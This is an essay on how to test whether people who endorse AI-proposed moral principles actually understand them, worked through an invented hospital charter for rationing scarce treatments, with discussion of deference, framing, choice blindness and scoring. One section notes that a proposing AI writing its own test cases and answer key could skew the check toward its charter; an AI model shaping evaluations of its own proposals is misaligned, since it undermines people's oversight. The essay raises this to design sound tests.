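# Testing whether people understand the AI-proposed values they endorse

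## What the tests are meant to detect

AI systems can draft moral principles as well as apply them. A developer might ask a model to propose rules for later models, and a hospital might ask one which patients to treat first. Whoever decides whether to adopt such a proposal will usually want to know whether people accept it, and the obvious way to find out is to ask them. But people may say yes because they have seen what the principles would do and agree with the reasons for them, or because the text reads well or the AI seems competent. Tests of endorsement try to distinguish these cases by changing something about the proposal, or about how people encounter it, and checking whether their acceptance changes.

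A *value system* is a set of principles, with their priorities and exceptions, that yields verdicts on cases. The *proposer* is the AI system that puts a value system forward. The testers ask a person, the *endorser*, whether they accept it.

### Why coherence is not enough

Philosophers have a standard procedure for making moral opinions coherent, and John Rawls named its end point *reflective equilibrium*. You begin with judgements about particular cases that you hold with some confidence, for instance that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others. You then look for principles that would yield those judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, you either amend the principle or decide that the judgement was a prejudice and drop it. Each change can create a new conflict elsewhere, so you repeat the process until no conflict remains that you would want to resolve.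 In the wider version, you also consider rival moral theories and your beliefs about people and society.

A machine is well suited to checking principles for conflicts, because forty principles make 780 pairs and a person would tire long before checking them all. But mistaken judgements can fit together as well as sound ones, so someone who starts out convinced that rich patients matter more can also reach equilibrium. Two people with different starting points may end up with coherent systems that contradict each other, and coherence gives them no way to choose between the two. Handing the work to a machine also hides moral choices from the reader. Whenever a principle conflicts with a judgement, the machine has to decide which to revise, and the finished system doesn't show those decisions.

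So people look for a check from outside the system, and human acceptance is the natural candidate. In *Human AI complementarity*, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who work on methods for overseeing AI with AI assistance, expect that humans will have to keep confirming that AI systems act on human values, partly because those values keep changing. In the discussion under the post, Bridgers argued more strongly that humans are by definition the source of information about human values, however hard it may be to get that information out of them. Her critic there accepted this, though he or she disagreed with much else. Bridgers also sketched a process in which people might criticise a constitution that an AI has drafted, and the AI would revise it and push back where the criticisms seem inconsistent.

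The definitional argument establishes that people must have a say for the result to be called human values, but not what kind of say would count. The pushback in Bridgers's sketch could bring someone to agree either by exposing a confusion in their objection or by wearing down a sound objection.

### A charter for scarce treatments

In an invented example, a hospital network has too few intensive-care beds and too little of a costly drug. It asks an AI to draft a charter for allocating them, and the AI proposes 40 principles, with an order of priority and a list of exceptions. The network then asks a panel of 400 citizens whether they accept the charter, and 312 of them (78 percent) do.

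Most of the principles look unremarkable on their own. One is that a scarce treatment should go to the patient who would gain the most years of life from it on average. Suppose a 25-year-old has a 20 percent chance of benefiting and would gain 50 years if the treatment worked, while a 78-year-old has a 95 percent chance and would gain 8 years. The expected gain is 0.20 × 50 = 10 years for the younger patient and 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 years for the older one, so the younger patient is treated. There is an 80 percent chance that the treatment does nothing for that patient, while the older one goes without a cure that would almost certainly have worked.

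This consequence is not absurd, since it follows if a year of life is worth the same whoever lives it. Many people would still recoil from it, though some would stop once they had thought about the alternative. The network cannot tell from the 312 acceptances how many panellists fall into each of these groups, or how many never noticed the consequence.

### What the acceptance should respond to

*Understanding-based endorsement* is acceptance that depends on grasping what the values imply and the reasons for them, so that it would change if those implications or reasons changed. A single round of questions cannot settle whether someone meets this definition, because it concerns what they would do if the implications or reasons were different. The tests therefore vary them.

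Suppose the drafters amend the principle so that no more than ten years of expected life count for any patient. The younger patient's score falls to 0.20 × 10 = 2, the older patient's stays at 7.6, and the older patient now ranks first. A panellist who accepted the original principle because of how it ranked such patients ought to notice the change and at least reconsider. The same holds if the ranking stays the same but the drafters change their reasons for it, for instance by defending the principle by the taxes that younger patients will pay instead of the equal worth of every year of life. Anyone who accepted the principle for the original reason has then lost that reason.

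Other changes should not affect acceptance of the principle. If the drafters reword it without changing its meaning, or if the network's chief physician rather than the AI presents it, its implications and the reasons for it stay the same.

Both halves of this need care. An endorser may decide, for good reasons, that an amended charter is acceptable too, so one person's continued endorsement proves little unless the amendment removes something they had given as their reason. Who presents the charter can also legitimately matter. Someone who learns that an insurer paid for it has cause to reread it more carefully, but not yet to think that the equal worth of life-years is a worse reason than it was. A person can also endorse the procedure that produced a value system without endorsing the system itself.

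Several other things can lead a person to endorse the same values. *Deference* is accepting values because the proposer recommends them, whatever the reasons given. A person who defers would still endorse the charter if someone replaced every argument in it, but might stop on hearing that a different adviser had written it. Deference is plausible here because *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found that good reasons made an AI's moral advice no more persuasive than no reasons. *Framing effects* make acceptance depend on the wording. "Treatment goes where it adds the most years" and "older patients will often wait behind younger ones who are less likely to recover" can describe the same rule, and a person who approves one sentence and rejects the other has not yet formed a view of the rule.

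Fluent presentation is harder to separate from good argument. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and distinguished two ways an argument can persuade. In direct justification, the hearer believes the conclusion because they are justified in believing the premises and see that the premises support it. In indirect justification, the hearer infers from how an expert argues that this expert knows more than the opponent and is therefore probably right. Goldman thinks the indirect inference can be reasonable, for example when one side answers every point and the other answers none. He is much warier of speed and smoothness, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have polish without the knowledge behind it. A language model can argue smoothly for almost any conclusion. Someone who endorses a value because the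 argument was smooth is still relying on the proposer, even after hearing all the reasons.

The tests are also meant to detect agreeableness. Some people say yes to most of what a polite questioner proposes, and they would have accepted a charter with the opposite ranking. Who presents the charter hardly affects their answers, so a test that only replaces the AI with a physician would not detect their agreeableness.

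### Understanding as a set of abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills has given the most usable account of what endorsers would need to have. She set it out in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and restated it four years later in a survey of the field. Take a moral claim *p*, say that the younger patient should have the treatment, and the reason *q* that makes it true, say that this patient's expected gain is larger. According to Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, a person understands why *p* if they judge that *p*, judge that *q* is why, and can, in suitable circumstances, do the following:

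- follow another person's explanation of why *p*;
- explain it in their own words;
- reach *p*, or at least "probably *p*", from *q*;
- reach a similar but different verdict *p′* from a correspondingly different reason *q′*;
- supply *q* when they start from *p*;
- supply *q′* when they start from *p′*.

In a later paper, *Understanding Why* (2016), she describes this as a kind of cognitive control over the claim and its reasons. The abilities that involve *p′* and *q′* best distinguish understanding from good memory. A panellist may have read that the younger patient comes first because of the larger expected gain, and may believe this and repeat it on request. The same panellist might then be asked about a third patient, aged 50, with a 40 percent chance of gaining 30 years. A panellist with control of the reason can work out that the expected gain is 12 years and put this patient ahead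 of the other two, but one who has only memorised the sentence cannot. On Hills's view, the second panellist can know why the younger patient comes first without understanding why.

She concludes that people gain abilities through practice, as they do with swimming, and usually not by being told things. So when a panel member reads a clear explanation and ticks a box marked "I understand", that is weak evidence that they do. People could still learn from an AI. In *Moral testimony*, Hills (2019) distinguishes transmission, which leaves the learner with second-hand knowledge, from propagation, which is teaching that gives them first-hand knowledge. A proposer that explains its reasons and gives endorsers cases to try for themselves could plausibly teach by propagation.

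The candidate tests probe these abilities to different degrees. In the table below, a *held-out case* is one the endorser has not seen and whose verdict under the value system they must work out.

| Test | What it mainly probes | In the charter example |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension check | Reaching verdicts in new cases; explaining in one's own words | The panellist ranks three patients in a held-out case and says why |
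| Change of wording | No single ability; whether the endorser recognises the same reason in other words | The same rule, stated as years gained or as who waits |
| Change of presenter | No single ability; whether the acceptance rests on the reasons at all | The chief physician presents the charter in place of the AI |
| Change of reasons | Seeing how a verdict shifts when its reasons shift | The defence by equal life-years gives way to one by tax revenue |
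| Strong counterargument | Following an explanation on the other side and answering it with one's own | A critic argues that near-certain rescue should come first |
| Paired rival presentations | Following two explanations and matching each reason to the verdict it supports | One AI defends the charter, another a rule that ranks by chance of recovery |
| Delayed re-evaluation | Whether the abilities last | The panellist returns after some weeks and ranks new patients |

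No row in the table covers all six abilities. The two tests that change the wording or the presenter don't directly cover any of them, and someone could pass both by being stubborn.

I have two reservations about using Hills's list as the target. First, her account concerns understanding why a single proposition is true. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, observes that most recent work shares this starting point and that the literature has not explicitly asked what the objects of moral understanding are. This matters for a charter, because an endorser could understand each of the 40 principles without understanding what happens when six of them apply to one patient. Second, Paulina Sliwa, who holds that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, objects in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017) that a list built around giving and following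 explanations is too narrow, and in particular that it leaves no room for the importance of first-personal experience. A retired nurse on the panel may see at once that something is wrong with passing over the patient of 78, but explain it badly. She will lose marks on tests that reward articulate answers, which is a real drawback of using explanations to test understanding.

### Is it wrong to defer?

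All of this treats deference as a defect, which some philosophers deny. The dispute is about what Hills calls pure moral testimony, a moral claim given without supporting reasons, such as a friend simply saying that eating meat is wrong. Hills thinks trusting such testimony is less than ideal, because a person who acts on it does the right thing without responding to what makes it right. But she accepts that some people judge so poorly that they would do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told. She cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but recognises only flagrant cases, and so should probably take the word of the women he knows.

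Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, goes further and argues that there is nothing specially wrong with moral testimony. People constantly ask friends for moral advice, and she thinks they have two good reasons for taking it. First, their own interests may bias them. A couple planning a wedding, for example, stand to gain if they decide it is fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money. Second, the friend may be better at applying the relevant concept, as an experienced radiologist is better at reading an X-ray. Sliwa adds that more reflection can make matters worse, since a biased person may rationalise the advice away. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) defends moral testimony more modestly. It grants that testimony yields at best knowledge and no understanding, but points out that this does not make accepting it bad.

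These arguments apply directly to the panel. A panellist of 75 has a stake in how the charter treats age, and might sensibly distrust their own reaction to the rule about expected years. If the AI is the better judge, deferring to it could be the panellist's most responsible choice.

Sliwa's defence does not extend to controversial questions, however, because she holds that testimony is not a reliable source of belief about them, moral or otherwise. If equally distinguished experts disagree about whether a painting is a Monet, its owner cannot settle the matter by picking one of them, and someone who became a consequentialist on another person's word would not be justified. Whether to ration by expected life-years is one of the most controversial questions in medical ethics. A defender of deference could answer that a very capable AI may be right where human experts disagree. That may be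 true, but if the hospital network already had good grounds for believing this, it would have little need for a panel to check the charter.

The main reply to the defenders of deference is that, even if they are right about the endorser, the tester may learn nothing more from additional endorsements that rest on deference. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Goldman suggests that an outsider learns nothing further about whether the guru is right by counting the followers, just as a rumour gains no credibility when another person repeats it uncritically.

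A little arithmetic makes the reply exact. Let *H* be the claim that a given principle is right. (A reader who doubts that principles can be right may take *H* to mean that the endorser would hold the principle after full reflection.) An acceptance *A* multiplies the odds on *H* by

P(*A* | *H*) / P(*A* | not *H*).

An endorser who accepts whatever the proposer recommends will accept this principle whether it is right or wrong. That acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds that the principle is right, and neither do 312 such acceptances. If endorsers instead worked through the implications and accepted, say, 70 percent of right principles and 50 percent of wrong ones, each acceptance would have a ratio of 1.4, and ten independent acceptances would multiply the odds by about 29. Real panellists read the same material and share many blind spots, so 29 is too high,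 but their acceptances would still raise the odds.

If the panel mixes the two groups, with four panellists in five deferring, and the tester cannot tell who defers, an acceptance has probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94 when the principle is right and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90 when it is wrong, a ratio of 1.04. A refusal can only come from someone who was judging, and its ratio is 0.06/0.10, or 0.6. On these assumptions, one refusal is much more informative than one acceptance, and a tester who reports only the 78 percent discards most of the evidence.

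Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, disputes Goldman's claim about the guru, arguing that the general principle behind it is false and that Goldman's formal argument for that principle depends on an illegitimate assumption. Uncritical agreement could be informative, for example, if the followers chose their guru well. If each panellist had tried several advisers over the years and settled on this one because its advice had proved sound, their deference would be evidence about the adviser. In the charter example, the hospital network chose the AI, so the panellists' deference doesn't provide this evidence. Even if they had chosen it themselves, their deference would be evidence of the AI's general reliability, which the network could examine directly without convening a panel. If panellists would defer on anything except outrageous proposals, their agreement is also informative, but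 it rules out only that the proposal is outrageous.

Calling an endorser deferential does not imply that they are irrational. The classification determines how much their endorsement should count as evidence for the values.

Even if all 312 panellists pass every test, that would not show that the principles they endorse are right. This matters because understanding why, in Hills's sense, is factive, meaning that nobody can understand why a principle is right if it is wrong. The tests can establish that people follow the charter's reasoning, restate it, extend it to new patients and defend it, but people can do all of this with a mistaken moral code, as educated slaveholders did. The figure of 1.4 in the calculation above was an assumption about how well careful people judge such matters, which no test of understanding measures. In a society with a settled prejudice against the old, careful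 people might accept wrong principles about age more often than right ones. The ratio would then fall below 1, and the considered agreement of 312 citizens would be evidence against the charter.

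## Checking whether endorsers can work out what the values imply

In a comprehension check, endorsers apply a value system to cases that nobody has worked through for them. The check is worth running before the other tests because their results are hard to interpret without it. For example, a panellist who still accepts a charter after a change of presenter may be persuaded by the charter's reasons, or may never have understood what it does.

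### Running the check

For the hospital's panel, the check would go in this order:

1. Before they read the charter, the panellists look at 60 pairs of patients and record which patient in each pair they would treat first.
2. The testers present the charter with its reasons and ask each panellist whether they accept it.
3. The panellists work through 20 held-out cases. For each they answer two questions: which patient would the charter treat first, and which would you treat first?
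4. They restate the charter's rule, and the reason for it, in their own words.
5. For several cases, they name a change in the facts that would reverse the charter's verdict. The testers then ask again whether they accept the charter.

The panellists give their own verdicts first because people are bad at recalling opinions they held even a few minutes ago, as the choice blindness experiments described below found. The testers need those verdicts to choose the held-out cases. Since the panellists have already seen the 60 pairs, the testers write a new version of each pair, with the same structure but different ages and odds.

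The two questions in step 3 separate what the charter implies from what the panellist thinks is right. If the testers asked only one question, a panellist who disliked the charter's verdict might give their own instead. Panellists should have the charter in front of them throughout, along with a calculator, because the check tests whether they can use the rule, and someone can understand the rule but be bad at multiplication.

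Two raters check the restatement for a few elements that the testers listed in advance, without knowing whether the panellist accepted the charter. For the principle about expected years, the elements might be that it weighs the chance of success as well as the years gained, that it does so because every year of life counts equally, and that a patient with a near-certain cure can lose out. Panellists should be free to answer aloud or through an example, so that someone like the retired nurse, who sees the problem but explains it badly, doesn't lose marks for her writing.

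Step 5 is the hardest to pass on general fluency. Suppose a 30-year-old has a 25 percent chance of gaining 40 years, and a 70-year-old has a 90 percent chance of gaining 10. Under the charter, the younger patient gets treatment because 0.25 × 40 = 10 expected years is more than 0.90 × 10 = 9. A panellist could reverse this by lowering the younger patient's chance to 20 percent, which leaves 8 expected years, or by raising the older patient's gain to 12 years, which makes 10.8. A panellist who answers "if the older patient had small children" has brought in a factor that is irrelevant under this principle. The question tests the ability central to Hills's account, reaching a different verdict from a correspondingly different reason.

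### Who should write the cases

The model that proposed the charter should not write the test cases or the answer key. A model trained on human approval may well produce cases that make its charter look sensible. Those will mostly be cases where the charter agrees with common opinion, which are the least useful for testing understanding. The same model probably also wrote the explanation that the panellists read, and that explanation could unintentionally cover the test cases.

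A deeper problem arises if the AI that proposed the charter also writes the answer key, because its interpretation then counts as correct. Where the AI has misread the charter, a panellist who reads it correctly loses a mark, while one who has learned to predict the AI's answers gains one. The check would then reward skill at predicting the AI, which fits well with deferring to it.

A better arrangement is for three people who had no part in the drafting, perhaps an intensive-care doctor, a nurse and a lawyer, to each derive the verdicts from the text alone. Where they disagree, the testers drop the case and report the ambiguity to the drafters, since an endorser can't be wrong about a question the charter leaves open. Some of the cases should come from people who oppose the charter, because they have the most reason to look for implications its supporters would rather not mention. Another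 AI could easily suggest more cases, but it may share blind spots with the proposer, so people should still settle the answer key.

Once the testers have fixed the answer key, they can give the same cases to the AI that proposed the charter. If its answers differ from the key, the AI applies the charter differently from how it is written, and the hospital network would want to know this before adopting either version.

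### Scoring

Suppose the testers set a pass mark of 15 correct answers out of 20. A panellist who guesses on every yes-or-no case reaches it with probability

[C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576,

or about 2 percent. That looks like a strict test, but guessing is not the main thing to worry about. A panellist who has barely read the charter can still answer every question with their own opinion. If the charter agrees with their earlier opinions on 80 percent of cases, and the 20 cases are typical, they will score 16 and pass with no understanding of the charter at all.

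*Discriminating cases* deal with this. They are held-out cases on which the value system disagrees with the endorser's earlier opinion, so anyone who projects their own opinion gets them wrong. These cases differ from person to person, as the four pairs of patients in the table show. The last two columns give the answers of panellists who project a simple opinion of their own onto the charter.

| Pair of patients | Expected years | Charter treats | "Younger first" | "Better odds first" |
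|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, 25% chance of 40 years; aged 70, 90% chance of 10 | 10 and 9 | Younger | Younger | Older |
| Aged 35, 10% chance of 40 years; aged 62, 60% chance of 15 | 4 and 9 | Older | Younger | Older |
| Aged 40, 80% chance of 30 years; aged 75, 50% chance of 10 | 24 and 5 | Younger | Younger | Younger |
| Aged 45, 70% chance of 5 years; aged 60, 40% chance of 20 | 3.5 and 8 | Older | Younger | Younger |

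If a panellist believes in better odds first, the top and bottom rows can show whether they are applying the charter or their own view, while the second and bottom rows do this for someone who believes in putting the young first. The table also helps with panellists who may have picked up a crude version of the charter. Someone who remembers only that it "favours the young" gets two of the four right. Someone who ignores the odds and chooses whoever would gain the most years if the treatment worked gets three. Case writers should therefore list the likely shortcuts and make sure that none of them would pass, which here means adding more pairs like the one in the second row.

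A sensible set has ten discriminating cases and ten on which the charter and the panellist agree, with a separate score for each half. If every case were discriminating, a panellist who noticed that the charter kept contradicting their opinions could score full marks by reversing them all. With both kinds of case, a person who projects their opinions gets about 0 on the discriminating half and 10 on the other, and a person who reverses them gets 10 and 0. If the testers require at least 8 in both halves, a guesser passes 0.3 percent of the time. A panellist who works out each case correctly with probability 0.9 passes 86 percent of the time. About one such person in seven fails, so it would be fair to offer a second set of cases.

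Finding ten discriminating cases per person takes a large pool. At 80 percent agreement, 60 pairs yield about 12, and some of those will be mistakes because people's recorded opinions are noisy. In an online experiment on political opinions in Argentina, people wanted to change about 7 percent of their answers within minutes, although nobody had tampered with them (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*). If 7 percent of the panellists' first verdicts were similarly accidental, 18.6 percent of all cases would be real disagreements recorded correctly, and 5.6 percent would be agreements recorded as disagreements. Nearly a quarter of the apparently discriminating cases would then not discriminate. This does little harm to the test, since someone projecting their opinions would still get only two or three out of ten right on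 average, but testers shouldn't read much into a single case.

The test results become useful when the testers compare them with who accepted the charter. Suppose 220 of the 400 panellists pass and 180 fail, and 143 of those who pass and 169 of those who fail accept the charter. Overall acceptance is still 312, or 78 percent, but it is 65 percent among people who can work out what the charter does and 94 percent among people who can't. This gap gives the network a reason to explain the charter again to those who failed, test them on new cases and see how many change their minds. It does not show that 65 percent of the public would accept the charter if they understood it, because those who passed may differ from the rest in education, age or patience. A later section discusses how many cases a charter of 40 interacting principles would need.

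### What medicine has learned from checking consent

Medical researchers have tested for decades whether people understand the clinical trials they join, because consent is supposed to rest on that understanding. Across 103 studies published up to October 2013, 76 percent of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time, and 75 percent understood the nature of the study. Only 52 percent understood randomisation, the use of chance to decide who gets which treatment, and 53 percent understood what a placebo was. Although 67 percent appeared to understand the risks, only 55 percent could name one. None of these figures had improved over 30 years. Participants did worse on several topics when researchers asked open questions instead of multiple-choice ones, which is a reason to include the restatement in step 4.

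The journal *PLOS ONE* has withdrawn an updated meta-analysis with newer pooled figures (*Retraction*, 2025), so testers should not use them. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), a separate systematic review, also describes patients' grasp of the basic components of consent as limited.

Most of these questions are about facts that participants have already been told. The charter's endorsers have to work out verdicts that the text does not state, so it would be surprising if they did much better. But low scores may be partly due to the documents. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) describes consent forms as long, legalistic and written at an 11th-grade reading level. If a panel scores low, the charter may likewise need rewriting before anyone draws conclusions about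 the panel.

An average score can also hide a mistake on an important item. *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not* surveyed men who had been eligible to join a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for prostate cancer. Over 80 percent answered correctly about the trial's aims, but only 12 percent did so about its additional risks and discomfort. A panellist could similarly understand most of the charter but miss its consequence for the 78-year-old patient. It makes sense to decide in advance which implications are serious enough that panellists must get them right, whatever their total score.

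The best-known remedy is *teach-back*, in which a clinician asks the patient to explain the information in their own words and corrects any mistakes. The review *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a meta-analysis in which interactive methods, particularly those with feedback or teach-back, appeared to work better than other ways of informing patients before surgery. But few clinicians seem to use it. In a 2021 survey that the review describes, 17 percent of internal-medicine residents said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans back.

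In the proof-of-concept study *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, patients understood risks and benefits better and also trusted their surgeon more. Both results are welcome in surgery, but the added trust could be a problem with a charter. If the proposer itself ran the teach-back, panellists might understand the charter better and also defer to the proposer more, and either change could raise acceptance. Someone other than the proposer should therefore do the teaching. The testers should also score the panellists' first answers before anyone corrects them, and use new cases afterwards, because someone who has just heard the right answer can repeat it.

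Structured capacity interviews go further than teach-back. Clinicians use them to judge whether a patient, such as one with dementia, can make a treatment decision. The most common is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), which takes a trained examiner 15 to 20 minutes, according to the scoping review *Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging*. The examiner describes the condition and the possible treatments, then scores four abilities. *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer's Disease* describes understanding as paraphrasing the information and appreciation as recognising that it applies to oneself. Reasoning includes comparing the alternatives and naming consequences that the examiner did not mention, which is close to what a held-out case requires. The fourth ability is expressing a clear choice.

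Scoring the four separately is important. *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease* reports that 76 patients averaged 1.8 out of 2 for expressing a choice, but only 0.7 for understanding benefits and risks and 0.7 for comparing the options. Healthy panellists would do better than people with Alzheimer's disease, but the result still illustrates how easily someone can give a clear yes without understanding the question.

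Medicine has no standard pass mark to adopt. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* notes that the MacCAT-T manual gives no threshold for competence, although some researchers have proposed cut-offs. For clinical trials, Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*, reviewed 148 studies and judged that only three instruments had strong evidence of reliability and validity. The most widely used instrument, the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire, was not among them. Of the three, one had been validated mainly in a low-literacy population in a single country, and another with volunteers acting out a consent conversation. In only 12 of the 148 studies did researchers test understanding before people consented, when they could still correct a misunderstanding. The hospital's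 testers have one advantage, which is that they can derive their pass mark from the scores that guessing and the known shortcuts would produce.

### Why testers should not ask people whether they understand

Asking panellists to rate their own understanding would be much easier than testing it, but psychologists have good evidence that people rate themselves too highly. High ratings are common, as in the survey *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, where research participants overwhelmingly reported a high level of understanding.

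In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, then to write out in detail how some of them worked, and then to rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. People had apparently mistaken being familiar with a device, or knowing that somebody could explain it, for being able to explain it themselves. The illusion was weaker for facts, procedures and the plots of films, where people can more easily tell whether they know something.

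In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues extended this to policies such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After explaining step by step how a policy would work, people rated their own understanding lower and took more moderate positions. Listing reasons for a position did not have the same effect.

Only part of this has replicated. In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio published three preregistered close replications of the policy experiments. Participants again reported less understanding after trying to explain a policy, but their positions became no more moderate. So the evidence that people overrate their understanding is stronger than the evidence that discovering this changes their minds. Testers can ask for a self-rating before and after step 4, and treat a large drop as a sign that the panellist had not thought the charter through. They cannot assume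 that a panellist who notices this will reconsider their acceptance. The wording of the request probably matters too. Asking panellists to "explain how the charter would choose between these two patients" may reveal a gap in understanding that asking them to "explain why you support the charter" would not.

It is uncertain how strong the illusion would be for moral principles, since they are not much like locks or carbon markets. A single rule about expected years resembles a procedure, and Rozenblit and Keil found a weaker illusion for procedures. Forty principles with priorities and exceptions are more like a machine with many parts, and people may overestimate how well they understand the way the principles interact.

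### Why a fluent defence is weak evidence

A panellist who defends the charter well may not have endorsed it for the reasons they give. Experiments on *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that someone has switched the outcome of your choice, give grounds for this doubt.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements about current controversies such as government surveillance of email. The questionnaire was on a clipboard with a patch of glue on its back. When people turned the first page over, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the glue, exposing reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have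 agreed that it should be permitted to. The experimenters then asked people to read several statements aloud, including two that had been reversed, and explain their ratings.

Sixty-nine percent of the participants missed at least one of the two reversals, even though the experimenters counted anyone who later claimed to have felt that something was wrong as having noticed. Three raters who did not know the original answers read the transcripts, and by their unanimous judgement 53 percent of participants then argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original position at least once. People missed 31 percent of the reversals even when their original answer was at the end of the scale, and those who said they held strong moral views in general were no better at noticing.

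Hall and colleagues also consider a more charitable reading. Many of the statements concerned questions on which a thoughtful person can see both sides, and being able to argue for either may be a sign of openness. People also trust their own handwriting, and when they notice a discrepancy they usually assume they misread the question. But the tester faces the same difficulty under this reading. If people can argue sincerely and coherently for a position they did not hold a few minutes earlier, such an argument does not establish that its reasons led them to the position, and may only show that they are good at finding reasons.

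The check relies mainly on answers that the testers can mark against a key, because these are harder to fake. A panellist can make up a justification for treating the 30-year-old first, but can't as easily fake knowing that the verdict reverses when the patient's chance drops to 20 percent.

Asking for a justification may also change what the testers want to measure. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues had 32 people in Singapore choose the more attractive of two faces. Sometimes the participants then explained their choice, and sometimes the rejected face was swapped in for the chosen one before they explained it. They noticed the swap at the time in only 17 percent of trials. Compared with when they had only chosen, they later preferred the face they had originally chosen by a wider margin after explaining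 their real choice, and by a narrower margin after explaining a swapped one. Both effects had disappeared when 25 of them rated the faces again about two weeks later. Judging faces is very different from judging moral principles, but the result is a reason to ask panellists whether they accept the charter before the restatement as well as after it. If acceptance rises only after they have explained the charter, some of the rise may come from the explaining.

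### Could confidence serve as a signal?

The Argentine experiment suggests that people may register a reversal without reporting it. Participants answered 12 questions about politics, and the website then showed them four of their answers again. For most participants it had moved two of these to the other side of the scale. People rated their confidence in each displayed answer and said whether they would like to change it. Of 4,848 altered answers, they let 55 percent stand. (The paper's figures for individuals are less reliable: it reports that 74 percent noticed at least one change and 36 percent noticed neither, which adds up to more than 100.)

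Rieznik and colleagues then looked at the altered answers that participants had not corrected. Average confidence in them was 74.2 out of 100, compared with 80.4 for genuine answers at a similar level of agreement. The researchers call this unconscious detection of self-deception, which is a strong claim. The participants may have been vaguely aware that an answer looked odd but not thought it worth correcting.

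Either way, a gap of six points is too small for a tester to use low confidence to pick out panellists who are defending a charter they don't really hold. Among the 816 people who missed both alterations, 60 percent were less confident in their two altered answers than in their two genuine ones. So even with genuine answers from the same person for comparison, a tester who picked the less confident pair as the altered one would be right about six times in ten, compared with five for guessing. The true advantage is probably smaller, because the altered answers were always near the middle of the scale, where people tend to be less sure anyway, and the 60 percent figure isn't adjusted for this.

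Confidence could still be useful when averaged across a group. If the panel's average confidence falls sharply on cases that involve one principle, the testers have a reason to interview people about it. High confidence should not reassure the testers, because people in the same experiment spotted only about 5 percent of the alterations when they were most confident in the altered answer.

### Understanding the charter and accepting it for something else

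A panellist may score 20 out of 20, restate the rule exactly and name every change that would reverse a verdict, yet accept the charter because the AI recommended it. Someone persuaded by the equal worth of life-years could give the same answers on the cases. The charter's fiercest critic might also score 20, as a lawyer can apply a tax code she thinks unjust. In the survey about the prostate-cancer trial, the men who agreed to take part and the men who declined differed little in what they knew about it.

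Answers to the second question in step 3 can hint at motives. Suppose this panellist reports that in all ten discriminating cases the charter would treat one patient first and she would treat the other, yet she still accepts the charter. She may be deferring, or she may believe that a hospital needs a single public rule and that this one is tolerable, which is a good reason to accept a charter she would not have written. The testers could ask her which it is, but her explanation would be a justification after the fact and would have the usual weaknesses.

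A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. Someone who accepts the charter but gets nearly every discriminating case wrong by giving their own earlier opinion has in effect endorsed that opinion rather than the charter. A high score rules out this explanation, but the person may still have accepted the charter out of deference, agreeableness or real agreement with the reasons for it.

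## Changing the wording and the order

If two versions of a charter have the same implications and give the same reasons, someone who accepts one but would have rejected the other is responding to something besides the content. To check for this, testers write equivalent versions, show each panellist one at random, and compare how many accept each version.

*Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) defines a person's belief as *determined by a frame* if they would have formed a belief inconsistent with it if only the frame had changed. Two inconsistent beliefs cannot both be right, so this person is wrong under at least one of the two wordings, although the test does not show which. Testers cannot observe what someone would have thought of a version they never read. But if they assign the versions at random to enough people, the two halves of the panel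 will be alike in everything except what they read, so a large difference in acceptance must come from the wording.

### Writing equivalent versions

The two earlier descriptions of the hospital's rule were "treatment goes where it adds the most years" and "older patients will often wait behind younger ones who are less likely to recover". They would make a poor test because the second states a consequence that readers of the first have to work out. If fewer people accept the second, the reason may be that they learned something relevant.

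A better pair would be "of every 100 patients who need the drug, exactly 60 will receive it, namely those with the most expected years to gain" and "of every 100 patients who need the drug, exactly 40 will go without it, namely those with the fewest expected years to gain". A reader can derive either sentence from the other. The full procedure for the hospital would be:

1. The testers write versions that differ in one respect at a time. One pair describes who receives the drug or who goes without it. Another puts the rule before or after the same five worked cases, so that everybody sees both the rule and its outcomes. A third changes the order of the principles. Readers may assume that the first principle in a list matters most, so every version states the priorities explicitly.
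2. Independent readers who do not know what the testers expect work out the verdicts for 20 cases from each version, and note any fact or reason that only one version contains. The testers rewrite or drop a pair if the verdicts differ or if a reader finds a morally relevant difference.
3. The testers choose an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference between two versions that they will treat as negligible, and work out how many panellists they need.
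4. A computer assigns each panellist one version at random. Everyone answers the same question about whether they accept the charter, then rates how strongly they hold that view.
5. The testers compare the difference in acceptance with the margin, and publish the figure for each version.

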